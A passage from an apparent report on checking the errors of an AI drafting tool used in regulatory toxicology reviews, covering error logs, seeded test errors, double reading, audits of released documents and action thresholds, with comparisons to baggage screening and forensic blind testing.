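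RADPEER's record suggests that managers who want to know which reviewers keep missing errors would learn little from the log, and using it for this purpose would bring in fewer entries. The chair of the Philadelphia department faced the same choice and promised not to use peer learning to calculate error rates for performance reviews, which eased the radiologists' fears.

Confidentiality will be harder for an agency than it was for NASA, because the agency can't destroy the original entry, which is probably a federal record. But it could have an office outside the review division hold the names, as NASA does for the FAA.

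An internal promise is also weaker than the regulation that protects pilots. The FDA has had three heads in 2026, and any of them could have withdrawn such a promise. Putting it in a published procedure would at least make a withdrawal visible.

### Analysts, replies and the power to act

Reports help only if staff can review them. When InvestigateWest interviewed Linda Connell, then director of ASRS, about ten part-time experts were reviewing every report, but they could fully process only 20%. Funding had not risen since 1997. In the 2012 hospital study, the staff responsible for patient safety could not see the information on a quarter of the reported events.

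An agency's log would be much smaller. Suppose a review division finishes 50 reviews a year and each adds 18 errors to the log, as in the earlier example with 400 passages. If an analyst spends half an hour on each error, the 900 entries take 450 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. Even a short-staffed agency can probably manage that, particularly if trivial errors get only a tally mark. Finding suitable people would be harder. NASA's analysts have worked in aviation, and an agency would similarly need a reviewer working with someone who understands how the tool retrieves and converts documents.

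An agency should find it easier to reply to reporters than NASA does, because NASA no longer knows who they are once it has returned the identification strip and deleted their details. NASA instead publishes a monthly newsletter with excerpts from reports, which has more than 33,200 subscribers. In the old Philadelphia system, a committee looked at significant discrepancies only at the end of each six-month period, and the original reader heard about one only if the committee agreed with it. An agency could tell both readers within days whether the error had turned up elsewhere and whether anyone could fix it, and could send the other divisions a short anonymous bulletin.

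Of these conditions, agencies are most likely to overestimate their power to change things. NASA cannot order an airport to repaint anything and depends on its cooperation. Hospitals can change their own rules, but the 40 reported events in the 2012 study led to only five policy changes. An agency can rewrite its standard prompts, stop the software from retrieving interim reports when a final one exists, or require a second reading for a kind of passage where errors recur. It cannot repair a language model that belongs to Google or OpenAI. The toxicologists who notice the faults may not control the software settings either, because an information office with other priorities does.

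The Los Angeles airport at least had to explain to someone outside the airport what it would do about its markings. An agency could similarly require one named official to answer each serious entry in the error log in writing within, say, 30 days. If the official missed the deadline, the review division would stop using the tool for that kind of passage until the answer arrived.

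## Measuring what the safeguards catch and acting on the results

An agency can appoint second readers, keep an error log and require an official to respond to every serious entry without knowing whether these safeguards catch errors. As the Sydney nurses' double-checks showed, a completed form doesn't prove that the check was effective. To find out, the agency has to test its readers on known errors, compare what two readers find, re-examine documents it has released, and track how often reviewers reject the tool's suggestions.

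### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a mistake that someone plants in test material. Suppose an agency's quality office plants 50 of them over a year and the second readers catch 35, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 56% to 81%. If they caught 140 of 200, the rate would still be 70%, but the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

The overall rate can also hide a weakness in catching one type of error. If 30 of the 50 seeds were false statements and 20 were omissions, the readers might have caught 26 of the false statements (87%) but only 9 of the omissions (45%). Readers who check each sentence against its source but never look for what is missing would produce roughly this pattern. Omissions are easy to seed because the quality office only has to delete a correct sentence and close the gap.

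The error log is the best source of seeds because it contains mistakes the tool has made. The quality office could use another study to recreate the dog study error, in which the tool used an interim report. Errors that nobody has noticed can't be copied this way, so a good score on seeds is weak evidence that they would be caught.

Seeds should also be rare. In the example with 400 passages, six errors remain when the second reader starts, and a single seed raises that to seven. A division that finishes 50 reviews a year and plants an average of one seed per review would collect 50 results a year. Putting all 50 seeds into one draft would be quicker, but it would change the task, because people search better when there is more to find.

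### Test images in baggage screening

Airports have used this kind of test on a large scale. Software inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses these images to measure screeners' performance and keep them alert. Airport managers check the scores every month, and screeners who fall below a target must take extra training. Officials may replace images that nearly everyone spots, and they check whether images that many screeners miss are unrealistically hard.

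Keeping screeners alert matters because people often miss things they rarely see. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers searched luggage X-rays for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when only 2% did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners did better when weapons became frequent, and that the improvement lasted after weapons became rare again.

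Other remedies have mostly failed in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that one team tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether seeding could replace a second reader, using simple images that imitated mammograms. In one condition, two people searched every image, and 4% of the images contained a target. In the other, one person searched each image, and extra targets raised that share to 44%. With the extra targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from harmless spots stayed about the same. The participants were young adults with no medical role, so radiologists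 might respond differently. Still, an agency that seeds errors should also count how often its readers "correct" passages that were right, since a rising catch rate may only mean that they have become more suspicious.

Unrealistic seeds can also distort the results. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 test images. They judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport spotted 88% of the test images in normal work, and some of that success may have come from recognising them as fake.

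TSA also had trouble with a separate programme in which testers tried to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. Local staff ran most of these tests, but the agency hired a contractor to run them at 40 airports, where screeners did worse than they had in the earlier local tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and most of the airports GAO contacted had difficulty finding testers screeners would not recognise. A review division that writes its own seeds could get inflated scores for the same reason, so a separate office should write them.

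### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center's work is closer to document review, because its analysts examine evidence and write reports that courts rely on. Since 2015 its quality staff have added invented cases to the analysts' normal workload. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff had submitted 973 of these cases by the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901, all satisfactorily. They recognised 51 as tests, from clues such as handwriting too neat for a police officer and fingerprints on parts of a crowbar where nobody would hold it.

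Keeping the tests secret is worth the effort. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a study by the US Centers for Disease Control in which most medical laboratories got perfect scores on tests they knew about but scored at least 27 percentage points lower on disguised ones. The laboratories had given the announced tests to their most experienced staff or analysed the samples repeatedly.

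Finding no errors in 901 cases is reassuring, but only 25 of those cases tested the firearms examiners' ordinary work. Finding no errors in 25 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%. The tests may also have been easier than the hardest real cases.

Some of the benefit came from finding faults in the procedure around the analysis. In one test, both the supervisor and the analyst missed a ticked box on a form for a fingerprint examination, so the laboratory added a third check. In another, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, but the quality staff had probably contaminated it. An agency should have a second person confirm the answer to every seed, or it may mark a careful reader wrong.

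Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. That is a lot for a regulator short of reviewers, though a single division with 50 seeds a year would need far less.

### Estimating errors from what two readers find

Seeds measure how well readers catch planted errors, but the agency also wants to know how many real ones remain. *Capture-recapture*, a method that biologists use to count wild animals, can estimate this from two readers' separate lists. If the first reader finds *n*₁ errors, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* errors are on both lists, the estimated total is

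*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose the 400 passages contain 20 errors. Each reader finds 14 of them, and 10 are on both lists. The second reader has found 10 of the 14 errors the first reader found, or about 71%. If he also found 71% of all the errors, the total is 14 / 0.714, or about 19.6. Together the readers have found 18 different errors, so one or two probably remain.

This works only if each reader's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other reader found it. The table shows what happens when the overlap is larger or smaller but each reader still finds 14 errors and the true total is 20.

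| Errors on both lists | Errors found by at least one reader | Estimated total | Actually still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 24.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 18 | 19.6 | 2 |
| 12 | 16 | 16.3 | 4 |

If both readers found the same 12 errors because they caught the obvious ones and missed the obscure ones, the agency would conclude that almost no errors remain when there are still four. This misleading estimate would also look more precise, because the usual margin of error is about three errors either way with 10 in common but only about one with 12. When readers have different strengths, the estimate is too high. With only 8 errors in common, the formula gives an estimate of four or five remaining errors when there are none.

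The English breast screening data show how far off the estimate can be. In the blind readings, the second reader caught 78% of 4,123 cancers but only 27% of those the first reader had missed. If the first reader also caught 78%, the formula estimates a total of about 3,480 cancers, of which the two readers together missed about 20. But about 660 cancers that neither reader had caught appeared within three years. Some of these had not begun to grow at screening, but the formula did not account for the others either.

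Two AI readers are a particularly poor choice for this method. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight set-ups of GPT-4o sort about 1,200 questions from the British parliament by topic. On 191 of them, all eight chose the same topic, but the human coders had chosen a different one. People can miscode questions too, but anyone who took agreement among the set-ups as proof would have counted all 191 as correct.

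Seeds can show whether two readers tend to miss the same things. If each misses 15 of the same 50 seeds and their misses are unrelated, they should have about four or five misses in common. If they have 10 in common, the second reader has missed two-thirds of what the first missed, which is close to the "high" level in the nuclear dependence formulas. The agency should then treat a low capture-recapture estimate as a minimum.

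The method also needs a change in the normal procedure. The first reader has usually corrected the errors she found before the second reader opens the draft, so their lists cannot overlap. For a few reviews each quarter, the agency could give the second reader the tool's original output instead. This makes sense only for a sample, because he would spend time finding errors that a colleague had already fixed.

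### Auditing released documents

Agencies can also look for escaped errors by checking a random sample of AI-generated passages from finished reviews against the sources. If they find no errors in 100 passages, the true error rate could still be about 3%, as with Utah's first 100 patients. Lonkar gives the exact upper limit at 95% confidence as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of passages checked without finding an error. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 error-free passages, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. At 15 minutes a passage, checking 100 passages takes 25 hours, 299 takes about 75 hours, and 2,995 takes almost 19 working weeks.

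In the 400-passage example, an average of 2.4 errors remain after both readers, or 0.6% of passages. At that rate, an audit of 100 passages would find no errors more than half the time. A clean audit of this size can rule out a very bad process but can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

The limit also assumes that the auditor finds every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only 60% of them, the limit rises from about 3% to about 5%. The calculation further assumes that the passages are independent. Lonkar warns that pages from the same document are not, because one badly scanned report can cause errors in twenty passages. A hundred passages from 50 reviews are therefore better evidence than a hundred from two.

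To find omissions, the auditor has to pick study reports at random, read them, and decide what the review should have mentioned. At four hours each, 25 reports take 100 hours. Even if the auditor finds no important omissions in that sample, the true omission rate could still be 11%. An agency can hardly do this for every product every quarter, but it could build up the sample over a year or two.

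### Comparing overrides with the tool's error rate

An audit of the tool's original outputs shows how often it is wrong, and the software can count how often reviewers override it. If the tool is wrong in 5% of passages and reviewers change the substance of only 2%, they must be missing at least three-fifths of its errors. This comparison takes little effort and can reveal a serious problem before any seeded error does.

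An override rate that matches the tool's error rate proves much less. In the 400-passage example, the tool makes 20 errors, or 5%. If the first reader also overrides 20 passages, she may have corrected 14 errors, missed six, and changed six passages that were right. Williams therefore measures reliance on AI by the share of correct output that people accept and the share of incorrect output that they catch. In this case, the reader accepts 374 of 380 correct passages (98%) and catches 14 of 20 errors (70%). To calculate these rates, someone has to check a sample of both overridden and accepted passages.

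An agency must calculate the tool's error rate from the outputs that reviewers saw, which the usage log stores. If it reran the tool, it would be measuring some different answers. When Yorke ran the same set-up five times, 5.4% of the questions got a different topic at least once.

Yorke also shows why the number of passages that software flags for review cannot replace either rate. With the same cut-off for the model's confidence score, the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across set-ups, while accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%.

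### Why the number of logged errors might fall

Suppose a division's error log received 60 entries last quarter and 30 this quarter, though staff used the tool equally often in both. The tool may have improved, the second readers may be tired and missing errors, or people may have stopped filling in the form. The table gives an invented example of each.

| | Last quarter | Better tool | Tired readers | Less reporting |
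|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool made | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors readers caught | 80 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Errors they logged | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors that escaped | 20 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of corrections logged | 75% | 75% | 75% | 38% |

The log looks the same in all three cases, but escaped errors halve in one and triple in another. An audit of the tool's original outputs shows whether it is making fewer errors. Seeds show whether readers have become less attentive. If they have, an audit of released documents should find more escaped errors. The agency can detect missing reports by comparing corrections in the drafts with log entries. Seed tests and audits will often use small samples, so a drop in the share of seeds caught from 80% to 70% in one quarter may be chance, but a drop to 40% on 50 seeds almost certainly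 isn't.

The baggage tests show how results can go missing without anyone noticing. In the 2013 financial year, nearly 14% of US airports sent TSA headquarters no test image scores. Officials mainly blamed new X-ray machines on which staff had switched off the test images, and older machines that could not upload scores automatically. Headquarters had no process for checking that every airport had reported. GAO also found that headquarters did not analyse the national data for trends in screeners' performance. A central team that monitors an error log should therefore list the divisions that sent nothing and ask them why.

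### Thresholds for action

Agencies should decide in advance how they will respond to each result, because a deadline makes it easy to explain away a bad result. Lonkar proposes setting a maximum error rate for each critical type of field before testing, and comparing it with the upper limit of the measured rate instead of the rate itself. High accuracy elsewhere doesn't compensate for exceeding one of these maximums, and nobody may relax them after seeing the results.

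The thresholds below are examples. An agency would have to set its own according to the harm an error could do.

| Result | Action | Condition for returning to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Two confirmed errors with the same suspected cause | Correct the prompt or the software setting | The tool handles the logged cases correctly in several runs |
| An audit finds material errors in more than 1% of one kind of high-consequence passage, or readers catch fewer than half the seeded omissions | Reviewers write that kind of passage themselves | 299 passages in a row without a material error, or a better catch rate on new seeds |
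| An error that could change a decision escapes, and staff can't find the cause or limit it to one kind of passage | Suspend the tool for all review documents | Staff identify the cause, fix it and retest |
| Any escaped error that could have changed a decision | Reopen past reviews that may share the fault | Staff have checked every affected finding |

Restricting one use of a tool is often enough. A tool that misreads scanned tables may still be good at comparing two versions of a product label. Similarly, US baggage screeners who fail a covert test must stop doing the task they failed until they complete retraining, but they can keep doing other work.

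Reopening reviews is less daunting if the agency has kept good records. Suppose it can tell from them that a faulty version of the text conversion software handled documents for 60 reviews, and that 12 of those reviews took a safety finding from a scanned table. Rechecking the 12 findings at four hours each would take 48 hours. If any of them is wrong, the agency can go on to check the other 48 reviews. It should check the findings before debating whether the original decision still stands, because the people who made that decision have a reason to think the error was harmless.

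Someone also has to confirm that the correction happened. TSA headquarters used to send airports recommendations after each six-month round of covert tests, but airports didn't have to follow them and headquarters didn't track whether they did. After GAO objected, TSA said it would retest airports 30 to 60 days after they submitted a plan to correct a failure.

### Retesting after an update

When a supplier changes the model, the agency should run the new version on a fixed set of stored tasks with known answers, including the errors in its log. If the old version failed 10 of 200 tasks and the new one fails four, the new version could have fixed eight old errors and added two. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the improvement may not be real. In Yorke's unchanged runs, any two runs disagreed on an average of 2.8% of the questions, equivalent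 to five or six tasks out of 200. Running each version several times helps separate a real change from this variation. The two new errors deserve a close look even if the total improves, because reviewers won't be expecting them.

The agency should retest its readers too, since they may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Suppose the new version makes four errors in 400 passages instead of 20, but the first reader now misses 60% of them instead of 30%. She then lets through 2.4 errors on average instead of six, a 2.5-fold improvement despite the fivefold drop in the tool's errors.

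### Keeping seeded errors out of real files

A reasonable objection to seeded errors is that one might end up in an approval. For example, a quality office might change a dose in a live toxicology review and forget to change it back, introducing the kind of error the safeguard was meant to prevent.

The Houston laboratory faced a similar risk, because a fake record could corrupt the shared databases its analysts use to link evidence to people and guns. Its DNA analysts compare unknown profiles with an internal list that includes the staff and purchased samples used in the fake cases, which keeps those profiles out of the national DNA database. The local fingerprint database holds five fake records at a time, and the sheriff's office removes them after the tests. For firearms tests, the laboratory uses guns with no history in the national ballistics database, so a fake cartridge can't link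 a real gun to an invented crime.

A regulator can go further by keeping seeds out of the official file altogether. The software would add a seed only to the copy on the second reader's screen, then reveal it and restore the original text once he had finished. Nobody could sign the review until the quality office had confirmed that the official file contained no seeds. A second reader who missed a seeded dose might still recalculate a safety margin from it and put the wrong margin into the review, so someone would have to recheck every change he made while the seed was in place.

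An agency that finds even this too risky can seed copies of closed reviews, on which no decision depends. Readers will probably realise they are being tested and take more care than usual, so their scores will be too high. Closed reviews are still a sensible way to begin, because the agency can check whether its software reliably removes the seeds before seeding live ones.

### Judging staff by their scores

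Reviewers may also object that managers will use the results against them. In baggage screening, managers do use test scores to judge individuals. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, as Riz à Porta and colleagues note.

A regulator would have far too little data to judge individual readers fairly. A second reader might see ten seeds in a year. If she catches seven, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. Among 20 readers whose true catch rate is 70%, about three would catch five or fewer of their ten seeds by chance. The agency should therefore report scores for a whole division and show individuals only their own results, with an explanation of each seed they missed.

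Houston's approach to its staff also seems to have worked. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, managers told analysts about the fake cases in advance and promised to treat any mistake like other quality problems. Analysts who correctly identify a fake case get a $10 coffee voucher from the director, and those who mistake a real case for a fake owe him a dollar. They have come to enjoy the contest, and their explanations of how they spotted the fakes help the quality staff make the next ones more convincing. Some also cite their results in court as evidence of their competence. When a reviewer recognises a seed, the agency should leave it out of the catch rate. If readers had recognised three of the 35 seeds they caught, the rate would be 32 out of 47, or 68%.
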